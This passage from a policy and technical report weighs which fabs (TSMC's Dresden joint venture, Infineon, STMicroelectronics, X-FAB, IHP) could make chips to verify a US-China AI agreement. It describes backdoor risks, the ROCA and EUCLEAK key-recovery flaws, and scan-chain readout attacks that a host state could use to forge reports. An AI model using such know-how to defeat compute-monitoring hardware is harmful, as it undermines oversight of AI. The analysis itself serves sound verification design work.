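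TSMC has shown how much it values its role as operator. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's earnings call in October, reports that chief executive C.C. Wei was asked who would own and run Terafab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's that TSMC might share. Wei answered that various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC had to operate the fab. If Bosch, Infineon and NXP ever bought a majority of ESMC, they would probably still depend on TSMC for the recipes and much of the engineering.

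### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government has a say in what TSMC does abroad. The economics ministry must approve large foreign investments, and it approved the one in Dresden. A 2025 amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation strengthened the ministry's power to refuse an investment or attach conditions on national security grounds. Officials have also said that overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind the best process in Taiwan, and more recently they have said two. This limit hardly affects ESMC, because TSMC already makes 2 nm chips in Taiwan.

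Taiwan requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of organisations that its companies may not supply without one. The permit system would not normally cover a chip sent from Dresden to Shanghai, because the chip leaves from Germany. But the Taiwanese government could hold up masks, technical files or equipment on their way from Taiwan to Dresden, or put pressure on TSMC. It owns about 6% of the company through its National Development Fund and has a representative on the board.

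Taiwan has tried to use chip exports to apply political pressure at least once. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the limits within days. A US-China agreement on AI would matter far more to Taiwan, which might fear that Washington had reduced its support for the island in exchange.

Inspection would also create a legal risk for TSMC's engineers. Taiwan's National Security Act sets prison terms of up to 12 years for passing secrets about "national core key technologies" to China, and these include chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. An engineer who explained a 12 nm recipe to a Chinese inspector in Dresden might be committing a serious crime. The 28/22 nm processes fall outside that category, although ordinary trade-secret law still protects them. They are also less sensitive in practice,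 because TSMC has for years made 28 nm and 16 nm chips at a fab in Nanjing, China.

### TSMC's record with Chinese customers

In 2019 China accounted for about a fifth of TSMC's revenue, and Huawei alone for about 14%. In May 2020 the US government extended its export rules to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it that September. In 2021 Washington put Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, on the Entity List, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from it as well.

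Chinese customers have kept buying the chips they are allowed to buy from TSMC. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts China's share of revenue at 9% in the last quarter of 2025, unchanged from a year earlier. That was about $3 billion. North American customers accounted for 74%.

The worst dispute began in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a piece of silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Analysts have estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million of these pieces. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity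 List. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### Beijing's likely objection

From what Beijing has said and done about Taiwan and TSMC, its case against the fab might run as follows:

1. Taiwan is part of China, and the authorities in Taipei have no right to a role in an agreement between Beijing and Washington.
2. TSMC follows US policy even when doing so costs it large Chinese customers.
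3. The United States would gain from a hidden flaw in a chip that reports on Chinese data centres.
4. Whoever supplies the recipes and masks could introduce a flaw that inspectors might miss.
5. China should therefore not rely on verification chips from ESMC.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is politically very important, but it need not rule out the fab. Beijing treats trade with Taiwan as trade within China, so buying from a Taiwanese company does not concede that Taiwan is a separate country. Beijing also let TSMC build a fab in Nanjing, even though the company needed Taipei's permission. An agreement would be harder for Beijing to accept if it named TSMC or gave Taiwanese officials a formal part in licensing the chips. The parties might avoid this by signing contracts only with ESMC, which is a German company, and by moving mask-making to Europe so that they need fewer permits from Taipei.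 Taipei could spoil such an arrangement by publicly claiming credit for it.

Ample evidence shows that TSMC follows US policy. It gave up its second-largest customer within four months of the 2020 rule, and its ties to the United States have since grown. It is investing $265 billion in new plants in Arizona, according to trend.at's *TSMC erneut mit überraschend deutlichem Gewinnsprung* (2026), and Wei has confirmed that it is also looking at sites in Texas. China's Taiwan Affairs Office has accused Taipei of handing the company over to the Americans. At full capacity, ESMC would produce only about 3% as many wafers as the whole of TSMC shipped in 2025, and the verification chips would be a tiny fraction of ESMC's output, so TSMC would have no commercial reason to defy Washington over them.

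In each of these cases, TSMC stopped deliveries openly, so they offer little evidence about whether it would tamper with chips. No public evidence suggests that TSMC has ever secretly altered a customer's chip, and if customers found out that it had, it could lose the trust its whole business depends on. This would not reassure Beijing much, because the buyers of Crypto AG's machines also had no public evidence of tampering for a long time. A stockpile would at least limit the harm if TSMC openly stopped deliveries.

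China's purchases might suggest that it already trusts TSMC's chips. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that a Chinese military research centre was simulating hypersonic missiles on a supercomputer with Phytium processors made by TSMC. Someone in China had evidently judged the risk of sabotage acceptable for weapons research. Huawei also wanted TSMC's chips for its AI processors years after TSMC had stopped supplying it.

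Neither buyer had a comparable supplier at home, though, so their orders may reflect need more than trust. The Chinese state's decisions when it has a choice are better evidence. It had the chips for its national identity cards made in China by the foundry Hua Hong, on older processes that Chinese fabs had already mastered. Support for domestic industry may explain this choice as well as security does, but the choice fits a pattern in which Beijing accepts foreign manufacture mostly where it has to. Chinese foundries could make a verification chip at 28/22 nm, so Beijing would be giving up a domestic alternative to satisfy Washington.

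A hidden flaw would also be easier to exploit in a verification chip than in a military supercomputer. The supercomputer can run disconnected from outside networks, but a verification chip has to send signed information to the rival, and secrets could leak through that channel. Past purchases therefore show that Chinese customers expect TSMC to make what they order in ordinary business, but they are weak evidence that Beijing would trust it to make a verification chip.

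Beijing would have one technical advantage at ESMC that it lacks at GlobalFoundries. Chinese companies have designed chips for TSMC's 28 nm and 16 nm processes for many years, and Chinese engineers work with those processes in Nanjing. Chinese laboratories could compare chips from Dresden with a very large number of others made in nearly the same way, which would make unusual structures easier to notice. Still, Beijing would probably refuse a guarantee processor from ESMC, as it would from GlobalFoundries. It might accept a simple signing chip after thorough inspection, if nobody presented this as a role for Taiwan.

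### How Washington might see the fab

The US government already relies heavily on TSMC. The company makes Nvidia's AI chips and has made components that go into the F-35 fighter, and the Commerce Department has awarded it up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs. Washington also knows from experience that TSMC will stop supplying a Chinese customer when told to. Washington would probably accept ESMC in principle, though it would be more comfortable with a fab in the United States.

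The Sophgo affair would still worry American officials. TSMC made a very large number of chips and either didn't find out who would receive them or didn't act on what it knew. This was a failure to check a customer rather than tampering in the fab, and a verification programme would have a known customer and an open design. But the affair suggests that Washington should not rely on TSMC's internal checks alone. Chinese companies have also spent years recruiting Taiwanese chip engineers, sometimes illegally, and an agent among the engineers who support Dresden from Taiwan could try to alter a manufacturing recipe.

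Washington would also have to consider what would happen to the fab if China blockaded or seized Taiwan. ESMC would lose much of its engineering support and perhaps its masks, and Beijing might gain control of TSMC. The German government could take over management of ESMC, as it did with Gazprom Germania, but it could not replace TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. A verification agreement would probably not survive such a war anyway. It would be harder to plan for a future government in Taipei gradually moving closer to Beijing, because the chips might already be in use in American data centres by then.

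## Would a European-owned manufacturer such as Infineon be easier to accept?

Owners outside Europe control both GlobalFoundries and ESMC. Infineon, Germany's largest chipmaker, is an obvious alternative. It has its head office near Munich and has sold security chips for decades. Its shares trade in Frankfurt, and the German state holds no stake. American fund managers such as BlackRock are among its larger investors, but no shareholder controls it, so there is no American parent company for Washington to put pressure on.

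Infineon's reputation in security comes from designing chips, though, and a verification programme would probably have its own open design. It would need a company that owns a suitable fab and will make other people's chips there. Infineon owns several fabs but uses them for its own products, and it does not run a general foundry business.

### Who makes Infineon's security chips

Infineon sells security controllers for bank cards, passports and computers. These small processors store keys and sign data. Infineon has delivered more than 10 billion built on a single security architecture (Silicon Saxony, *Infineon 10 billion chips with Integrity Guard delivered*), or about 500 for every frontier AI chip in the world.

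Outside foundries make many of Infineon's controllers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies the controllers and lists some of the factories in its reports. According to BSI (2024), TSMC makes the TEGRION SLC21, a recent controller with encryption meant to resist quantum computers, at its Fab 15 in Taiwan. A 40 nm controller comes from Singapore, according to BSI (2025). Both GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC make 40 nm chips there.

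Infineon probably makes some older controllers itself. In August 2025 the BSI renewed its certificate for a 65 nm family made on two wafer lines. BSI (2025) does not identify the lines, but it cites audits of an Infineon site in Dresden and of TSMC's Fab 12A in Taiwan, so the lines are probably there. If so, Infineon can make a secure chip with built-in flash memory in Dresden, though 65 nm is at the coarse end of the range that suits a verification chip. These controllers have 16-bit processors and the slow interfaces of a bank card, so a similar chip could sign power readings but could not keep up with a link between AI chips.

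The audits also show that Infineon is used to outside inspectors. TÜV Informationstechnik, the German laboratory that carried them out, found minor shortcomings in Dresden and at an Infineon IT site in Klagenfurt, Austria, and Infineon had until February 2026 to correct them. For the TEGRION chip, the laboratory checked security features of the layout in the design files and on the finished product. The United States and China do not have to accept the results, however. Most certificates of this kind are fully recognized only among a group of European countries. The wider arrangement that includes the United States covers only the lowest two of seven assurance levels, and China does not belong to it.

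Infineon's new fab in Dresden does not change much. It cost €5 billion and opened on 2 July 2026, several months early, according to Infineon (2026). GTAI's *Almost a Billion Euros Approved for German Chip Factory* (2025) reported that the EU had approved €920 million of German aid for it. The fab makes power chips, which switch and control large currents, and analog and mixed-signal chips. Mixed-signal chips contain some digital circuits, so the fab can make some logic, but manufacturers usually tune such processes for high voltages and precise signals, not for density. Infineon has not announced any 28 nm or 22 nm logic there, and it took its share in ESMC partly to secure such chips. With a suitable secure memory, the new fab might make a slow signing chip, but it could not make a fast network tap.

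### Two flaws that passed certification

Infineon's security chips have had two serious flaws that nobody has linked to sabotage. Both were in the cryptographic software library that Infineon supplies with its controllers.

In October 2017 Czech researchers and their colleagues disclosed that Infineon's library generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signature. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers. The library chose these from a far smaller set than a random choice would have allowed, so an attacker could compute the private key, according to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017). *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec 2017) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common length, would take at most 100 years on one processor core. Many cores can share the work, so a government with 10,000 of them would need less than four days.

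The flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, security tokens and the security chips inside many computers. Some of the chips dated from 2012, as CRoCS's *Public disclosure* noted, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for at least five years. During that time the affected products passed both American and European certification, according to SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017).

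Flaherty reported in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability* that the researchers had told Infineon about the vulnerability in February 2017, eight months before they went public. Microsoft, Google, HP and others issued software updates, but these could not strengthen keys that a chip had already generated, so users had to replace those keys as well. Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft at that point, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

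The other flaw concerned signatures based on elliptic curves, a newer method than RSA. Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, showed in *EUCLEAK* that the time the library took for one calculation depended on secret numbers. Someone with specialist equipment could recover the chip's private key from measurements taken in a few minutes next to it. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to websites, and found the same weakness in two newer Infineon products. Roche concluded that every Infineon security controller running the library was vulnerable, across four process generations from 90 nm to 28 nm. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations.

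Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024, but owners of older devices could not install the update. Some products had to be recertified with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The certificate that the BSI renewed in August 2025 covers a newer version of the elliptic-curve library and three versions that Roche lists as affected, provided programmers follow Infineon's security instructions. These instructions presumably explain how to prevent the leak, but Infineon sends them only to customers.

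A thief needs the YubiKey itself to extract its key, which gives the owner some protection. A verification chip would lack that protection because it would spend years in a data centre belonging to the state it monitors. If that state's engineers recovered the key, they could sign false reports. If the chips used weak RSA keys, either government could also work out the private keys from the public ones, which both would hold, and forge reports from the other's chips.

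### What the flaws imply for open and closed designs

Even an honest fab would have made these chips with the same flaws, because the mistakes were in the software. Inspectors could have compared every transistor with the layout and found a match. Infineon kept the software closed, and the certification laboratories missed the mistakes despite their privileged access to the products. Outsiders found them without access to the source code. The Czech researchers noticed patterns in public keys, and Roche worked out how the library behaved by studying a programmable card with a similar chip.

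A flaw that goes undetected through 80 evaluations and looks like an accident would be nearly ideal for someone who wanted to plant a backdoor. Even without suspecting Infineon of bad faith, Beijing could conclude that a German certificate cannot rule out a backdoor, and Washington could reason the same way. Infineon was not unusually careless. NinjaLab published a comparable flaw in older NXP chips in 2021, and in 2019 another team found one in a certified security chip from STMicroelectronics.

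These cases favour an open design, though less strongly than they might seem to. If the code is public, each government's cryptographers can read it, build it themselves and check a repair before installing it, but someone still has to look carefully. In 2006 a programmer's change to Debian, an open-source operating system, made the keys it generated easy to guess, and nobody noticed for nearly two years. That is less than five or fourteen years, but a handful of cases proves little. The better reason to expect an open verification chip to be reviewed thoroughly is that two rival governments would each pay experts to find the other's tricks.

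Infineon could in principle let both governments inspect the design of one of its existing controllers. This would save years of design work, but it might expose protections that its bank and passport customers rely on. A new open design would avoid that conflict. It would need a secure way to install software updates approved by both governments, or the next flaw might force them to replace every chip.

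### STMicroelectronics at Crolles

STMicroelectronics (ST) is much closer than Infineon to owning the right fab. At Crolles, near Grenoble in France, it makes chips on 300 mm wafers in a 28 nm FD-SOI process, and it has added an 18 nm version developed with South Korea's Samsung. Both are available with phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a material between two solid states and can replace flash. In November 2025 ST announced a fast microcontroller that uses the 18 nm process and this memory. Soitec, which makes the special wafers for FD-SOI, has its main factory in the neighbouring town.

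ST planned to raise capacity at Crolles to 14,000 wafers a week by 2027. At that rate, verification chips for all the world's frontier AI chips would take less than two days of output. ST also designs its own security controllers and has made them at its French fabs.

STMicroelectronics is legally Dutch, has its headquarters in Geneva, and lists its shares in New York, Paris and Milan. France and Italy own about 27.5% of it through a holding company they share equally. The two governments do not always agree, as in 2025, when Italy wanted to replace the chief executive and France did not.

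ST's ties to France have some appeal for Beijing. French courts or ministers helped Fruehauf and Dresser deliver goods against Washington's wishes. A French government that wanted a verification agreement to succeed could use its shareholding to press ST to keep delivering. But France also has capable intelligence services that might want their own backdoor, and the state's large stake makes it harder to argue that ST would refuse them.

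In November 2024 ST announced that Hua Hong, the foundry that made the chips for China's identity cards, would make 40 nm microcontrollers for it in China by the end of 2025. Chinese engineers are therefore likely to learn one of ST's processes well, and Chinese laboratories could compare chips from France with chips made in China. This would help only if the parties chose the 40 nm process, which is not FD-SOI. Washington might object to the arrangement, because people who know how a process normally runs are also better at hiding a change in it.

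ST has experience with other companies' designs, though it is not a general foundry. It makes custom chips for large customers, including SpaceX, which uses them in its Starlink satellite terminals. Universities and small companies can have prototypes made in some of ST's processes through CMP, a service in Grenoble. ST therefore has process design kits for outside designers and staff who can support those designers. In 2022 it agreed to build a shared fab at Crolles with GlobalFoundries, which would have brought a general foundry business to the site, but the plan stalled.

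### Bosch and NXP

Bosch is the best protected of these companies against a foreign buyer. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares, and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Its Dresden fab, which opened in 2021, makes 65 nm chips on 300 mm wafers, mostly for cars. Bosch has no established line of security controllers and makes chips mainly for its own use. It could perhaps make a slow signing chip if it had a suitable secure memory.

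NXP, in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, is one of the largest designers of chips for bank cards and passports. Its shares trade only on Nasdaq, and American funds hold many of them. Its fab in Nijmegen makes chips at about 140 nm and above, so NXP buys its denser chips from foundries. NXP was a key driver of the effort to get BSI certification for GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab to make secure products, according to New Electronics' *GlobalFoundries Dresden certified to manufacture secure products*. GlobalFoundries obtained the certificate in 2020. A government that chose NXP to avoid an American-owned fab might therefore still get chips made in an American-owned fab.

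| | Main owners | Densest digital process at its own European fabs | Work for outside designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Many investors, none in control | Probably 65 nm, Dresden | No general foundry service |
| STMicroelectronics | France and Italy about 27.5%, many others | 18 nm, Crolles | Large customers and prototypes |
| Bosch | Charitable foundation, about 94% | 65 nm, Dresden | Little |
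| NXP | Many investors, largely American funds | About 140 nm, Nijmegen | No general foundry service |

### Does European ownership make a company neutral?

A European owner removes the danger that an American head office would pass on an order from Washington. But it is doubtful that these four companies are neutral in the sense people usually mean, which is having no strong reason to side with the United States.

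Infineon, STMicroelectronics (ST), NXP and Bosch all depend on American business. Apple has at times accounted for about a fifth of ST's sales. Infineon bought two large American chipmakers, International Rectifier and Cypress, while NXP and Bosch own fabs in the United States. Every advanced fab in Europe also uses American machines and design software. These companies would therefore have as little commercial reason as TSMC to defy Washington over verification chips.

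Their home countries, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, also belong to NATO. Infineon has a large fab at Villach in Austria, which is not a NATO member, but that fab makes power chips. Being based in a neutral country would not be enough to establish trust either, since Crypto AG, the cipher-machine maker that the CIA secretly co-owned, was Swiss.

Beijing could add that the former parents of two of these companies took part in such operations. Siemens, which owned Infineon's business until 1999, gave Crypto AG technical and commercial advice. In the 1980s Philips, which later spun off NXP, sold a pocket device for sending encrypted text and replaced the device's strong cipher with one from the US National Security Agency. Both cases happened before Infineon and NXP became separate companies, and there is no public evidence that either company has done anything similar. But the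 cases show that American intelligence could get help from European-owned companies.

Washington does not treat European companies as its own. In 2017 Infineon had to give up its purchase of Wolfspeed, an American maker of advanced power and radio chips, because of US security concerns. Yet the US government has put Infineon's chips in its passports, so it evidently trusts the company with some sensitive work. Chinese banks bought most of the chips for their early chip cards from NXP but switched to domestic suppliers as those improved. Beijing likewise chose a domestic foundry for its identity cards.

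Beijing would still probably prefer Infineon or ST to GlobalFoundries. To interfere with either European company, the United States would have to work through a foreign government, a customer or an agent on the staff, and each of these is slower or riskier than going directly to GlobalFoundries' American head office. The preference would matter most for continuity of supply. To check that the chips had not been tampered with, Beijing would want its own inspectors in any of these fabs, and even then it would probably refuse a guarantee processor.

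Of the four companies, only ST has a European fab with a process dense enough for most verification chips. ST has shown no known interest in making them. The French and Italian governments would have to persuade it to let Chinese and American inspectors into a fab full of other customers' wafers, for an order that would give the fab about two days' work.

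## Could the older processes of X-FAB or IHP be enough?

A verification chip that only signs power readings does not need the dense processes at Crolles or GlobalFoundries Dresden, so X-FAB, a foundry group with its registered office in Belgium, or IHP, a German research institute, could make it at 110 nm or above. An older process makes the chip easier to inspect. Older fabs also rely less on restricted machines, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan aim their controls on chipmaking equipment mainly at advanced nodes, and a 130 nm line can run on earlier machines sold second-hand. Chinese foundries have run processes of this age for about twenty years, so Chinese inspectors would know what a normal production line looks like.

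### A 1970s processor for nuclear inspections

Researchers in nuclear arms control have taken the preference for old technology much further. An inspector can identify a warhead by its gamma radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Since around 1990, laboratories have therefore worked on "information barriers", devices that take the measurement but show only a pass or a fail. The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, observed that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides, and they blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. One earlier prototype used Windows XP, and their own first attempt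 ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor with proprietary parts.

For their second attempt, they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, made in an 8,000 nm process. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that "scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

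Kütt and Glaser added two cards to the computer, one to power a standard radiation detector and one to digitise its pulses. The computer sorts 262,144 pulses by energy, merges the result into 12 bins and compares these with a template recorded from a trusted warhead:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected object and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A large total means the two differ, and the object passes if the total stays below a threshold agreed by both countries. Kütt and Glaser tested the device on laboratory radiation sources rather than warheads. A cobalt-60 source represented the genuine object, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added represented the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly distinct. At the count rates they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes.

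They gave two reasons why age helps. The old processor can do so little that a hidden program would be extremely hard to fit in, and nobody who made processors forty years ago could plausibly have sabotaged them for an inspection device that did not yet exist. The second reason is stronger, but it does not apply to a new chip made on an old process, because the fab's staff would know what they were making. Only chips that were already in warehouses before anyone discussed AI treaties would have this protection. The 6502 would be a poor choice because it has no internal memory for storing a key.

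Both parties can watch the warhead device throughout an inspection, but the monitored state would have a verification chip to itself for years and could attack it in that time. The larger features of an older process would help that state's engineers as well as the inspectors, because a wide wire is easier to reach with a needle and a large transistor is easier to read with a laser. An older process therefore makes it easier to check that the chip matches its design when it arrives, but makes its security afterwards depend more on the sealed enclosure.

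### X-FAB

X-FAB designs no chips of its own. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue as $870 million, from more than 400 customers, and lists six fabs: Erfurt, Dresden and Itzehoe in Germany, Corbeil-Essonnes near Paris, Kuching in Malaysia, and Lubbock in Texas. X-FAB's processes range from 1,000 nm to 110 nm.

Lubbock and Erfurt would be no use for a verification chip, because Lubbock specialises in silicon carbide power chips and Erfurt is giving up CMOS, the standard technology for digital logic. A slide in *Expansion for what comes next* (Macq, 2025), a presentation to investors by X-FAB's chief executive, suggests that the 110 to 180 nm processes run at Kuching and Corbeil-Essonnes. Corbeil-Essonnes, in France, is therefore the most likely European site. Kuching offers more volume, as X-FAB (2025) was raising its capacity from 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. At the higher rate, the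 22,000 wafers needed for ten million large chips would take about half a month.

In December 2025 the European Commission approved about €128 million of German aid for a new X-FAB clean room in Erfurt. The final grant was €127.4 million, with €80.3 million from the federal government and €47.1 million from the state of Thuringia, according to Evertiq's *X-FAB receives €127 million to build new cleanroom in Erfurt* (2026). The clean room will make photonic chips and microsystems, such as tiny mechanical sensors, with first production due at the end of 2028. It will not add capacity for digital chips, but it might help with packaging, because heise reported that X-FAB is to combine its sensors with packaging techniques that do not yet exist in Europe. In return for the aid, X-FAB must give priority to EU orders in a crisis, as GlobalFoundries must.

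Two Belgian families own nearly half of X-FAB. Elex, the Duchâtelet family's holding company, has 25.0%, and Sensinnovat, the De Winter-Chombar family's, has 24.4%, according to X-FAB's shareholder table. The Malaysian state of Sarawak, where Kuching lies, has 11.4%. The families used to control the company jointly. In November 2023 they divided their shares between them, and X-FAB's *Transparency Notification* says that they no longer act in concert and that nobody controls the company. If they voted together again, their 49.4% would probably be enough to win most votes at a shareholders' meeting.

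Beijing might accept this ownership more readily than that of any company considered so far. X-FAB has no American parent, and neither France nor Germany is a major shareholder. Malaysia has good relations with China and is not a treaty ally of the United States. Sarawak also has influence beyond its shares, since the chairman of X-FAB's board, Hamid Bugo, once headed the state's civil service. Washington could worry about Chinese pressure on Sarawak for the same reasons, though it would have some leverage over the company through its Texas fab.

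X-FAB would also have a slightly stronger commercial reason than STMicroelectronics to take the order. X-FAB's *Interim Report* (2026) shows a loss of $13.9 million for the first half of the year and describes job cuts. If a wafer sold for $1,000, which is only a guess, an order for 22,000 wafers would bring in $22 million, or about 2.5% of X-FAB's annual revenue. X-FAB keeps its processes running for more than 15 years, so the parties could order replacement chips long after a larger foundry might have closed its line.

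### A security chip at 110 to 180 nm

In the 2000s, card makers built many of their security controllers on processes of about this density. Such a chip has room for a small processor, the usual cryptographic circuits and hundreds of kilobytes of memory, which is enough to sign statements and keep a log.

X-FAB's weak point is the memory for storing the key. The company offers one-time programmable memory, which could hold a firmware counter, and several kinds of rewritable memory. In 2025 it added a flash memory of about 128 kilobytes, ready for prototypes, to its 110 nm process. X-FAB advertises this memory as reliable in cars at temperatures from −40 to 175 °C. It is not known to offer memory that a laboratory has certified against physical attack, so the designers would have to add protection themselves, for example by encrypting the stored key and covering the memory with a mesh of wires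 that detects drilling.

X-FAB mainly makes analog and mixed-signal chips, which would be an advantage for monitoring power. A signature on a power reading proves only that the chip received that reading. If the sensor is a separate part, the host can feed false values into the wire between the sensor and the chip. X-FAB could eliminate that wire by putting the measuring and signing circuits on one piece of silicon. The host could still route electricity around the sensor, so inspectors would also need to check the cabling.

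### IHP and its open design kit

IHP, the Leibniz Institute for High Performance Microelectronics, is in Frankfurt (Oder), on Germany's border with Poland. The German federal and state governments fund it, and it has no shareholders. It runs a pilot line, a small fab for research and prototypes. The line's 130 nm process combines ordinary CMOS logic with very fast silicon-germanium transistors.

IHP's most unusual asset is an open process design kit (PDK). Most fabs keep theirs confidential, but IHP has put a version online under a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially. The kit includes the layouts of standard logic cells and memory blocks, the rules a layout must follow, and models and measurements of the transistors. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists three other open kits, but they are for the processes of two American companies,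 SkyWater and GlobalFoundries.

An open process design kit (PDK) removes a serious obstacle for two states that must agree on a layout. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Basilisk* that if the design, the design software and the PDK are all open, outsiders can reproduce the final layout and check that its logic matches the original description. The United States and China could each start from the same published source, run the software on their own computers and compare the resulting layout with the file sent to the mask shop. Neither would need the fab's permission or have to trust closed programs from design-software companies, most of which are American.

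Basilisk, a processor from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, shows that the method works on a chip of realistic size. IHP made the chip, which has 2.7 million logic gates on 34 mm² and runs Linux. In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) produced the layout from the design files in about 26 hours on an ordinary server processor, so a government could repeat the process many times. Students can learn these methods too. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes a small microcontroller that students prepared for IHP's process with open tools, as a trial for a regular course. A malicious change would be harder to hide in a layout if more engineers knew IHP's design kit.

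The open kit is limited as evidence because it describes what the fab can print, not how the fab processes the wafers, so a dishonest insider could still alter the transistors. As of 2024, IHP called the kit a preview and did not intend it for production. The kit is based on a confidential version with a longer record, which IHP's customers have used for chips made "in significant quantities".

### The open security chip

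IHP also led a German project called HEP, which built a hardware security module, a chip that keeps keys and encrypts data, using open tools as far as possible. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes a small processor based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence fee. The processor has 256 kilobytes of working memory and a target speed of 25 MHz. Fraunhofer's chip from Dresden has the same amount of working memory, four times the speed, and permanent storage that the HEP chip lacks.

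The team built three versions in 2023. The first had an unprotected circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. The second and third used masking, which splits each secret into random parts so that the chip's power use reveals nothing about the secret. The team wrote a program that does most of the masking automatically and tested the result on a reprogrammable chip, but had yet to test it on IHP's own silicon. The first two versions worked, according to OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain*. Engineers were still testing the third, which they had built with a newer set of open tools.

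Masked AES would not be enough for a verification chip. AES uses the same key to create and check a message's authentication code, so anyone who can check the chip's reports could also forge them. Reports between rivals need public-key signatures, and the masking does not cover the calculations behind them. The flaw Roche found in Infineon's controllers was in a public-key signature calculation.

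The HEP team also used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design behaves as specified. They wrote down what each instruction should do, and a program searched for any case, within a set number of steps, in which the processor did something else. The search found several rare bugs. To test the method, the team planted errors in the design and checked whether the program rejected them. Such a proof is much stronger than ordinary testing, but it covers only the properties that people specified, and it applies to the design rather than the finished chip.

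Some steps still needed closed software. The team used commercial tools to insert test circuits and to check the layout against the fab's rules and the intended circuit. IHP then used its own proprietary tools to fill empty areas with dummy metal, a normal step that keeps the wafer flat. The mask shop therefore received a different file from the one the designers had produced, so two governments that had approved the designers' file would have to examine the changes as well. The team planned to replace the closed tools with open ones.

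The test circuits were themselves a security problem. They connect a chip's internal registers into a chain so that a test machine can read them. Members of the team located these registers on an IHP-made chip and on a commercial reprogrammable chip. They showed that an attacker with optical equipment could read secrets from the registers even with the test mode switched off. A host state's laboratory could do the same to a verification chip if the laboratory got through the enclosure.

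The HEP chip is also too complex to check by eye. Sauter and colleagues put its logic at about 230,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, the logic alone has more than 200 times as many transistors as the 6502. Inspectors would need software to compare the chip with its layout.

### Two missing parts

The HEP chip has no non-volatile memory and no trustworthy random number generator, because Henkes and colleagues found no suitable open designs. A verification chip could work without non-volatile memory, though this is inconvenient. Some security modules already keep their keys in ordinary memory powered by a battery, and cut the power to erase them if someone breaks in. Basilisk, a much larger chip, leaks an average of 437 microwatts when idle. An AA-sized lithium battery stores about 9 watt-hours, which could supply that for a little over two years, and the chip would need the battery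 only during power cuts and transport.

The random number generator is harder to do without, because the chip cannot safely generate its own key without one. IHP (2025) announced in July that two Taiwanese companies, eMemory and its subsidiary PUFsecurity, would supply ready-made security blocks for its process. One is memory that can be programmed only once. The other generates random numbers and derives a unique fingerprint, which can serve as a key, from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. IHP expected the first production runs with these blocks to be possible by mid-2026. But the blocks are free only for non-commercial academic research, so a verification programme would need a separate licence. Beijing would also object to Taiwanese suppliers for the part of the chip that holds the key. Unless the companies let both governments read the blocks' full design, the governments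 could not inspect the part of the chip where openness matters most.

A follow-on project, RheinMain University of Applied Sciences' *DI-SIGN-HEP*, aims to fill the gap with open parts. It runs from June 2024 to May 2027, and its goals include adding a random number generator and non-volatile memory to the open PDK and preparing the module for certification. The partners also want to fit their module into Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips. Caliptra gives a chip an identity, records what software it starts and lets it prove this to others, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. A verification chip needs similar functions.

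AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra and make up the committee that settles its major technical questions, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). China could read the whole design but would have no vote on changes to it. The parties could avoid this by copying one version and maintaining it together. The DI-SIGN-HEP partners complain that Caliptra's programming language ties users to proprietary tools. This is less of a problem now that the Basilisk team has written open software that reads the language directly.

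### What a 130 nm chip could monitor

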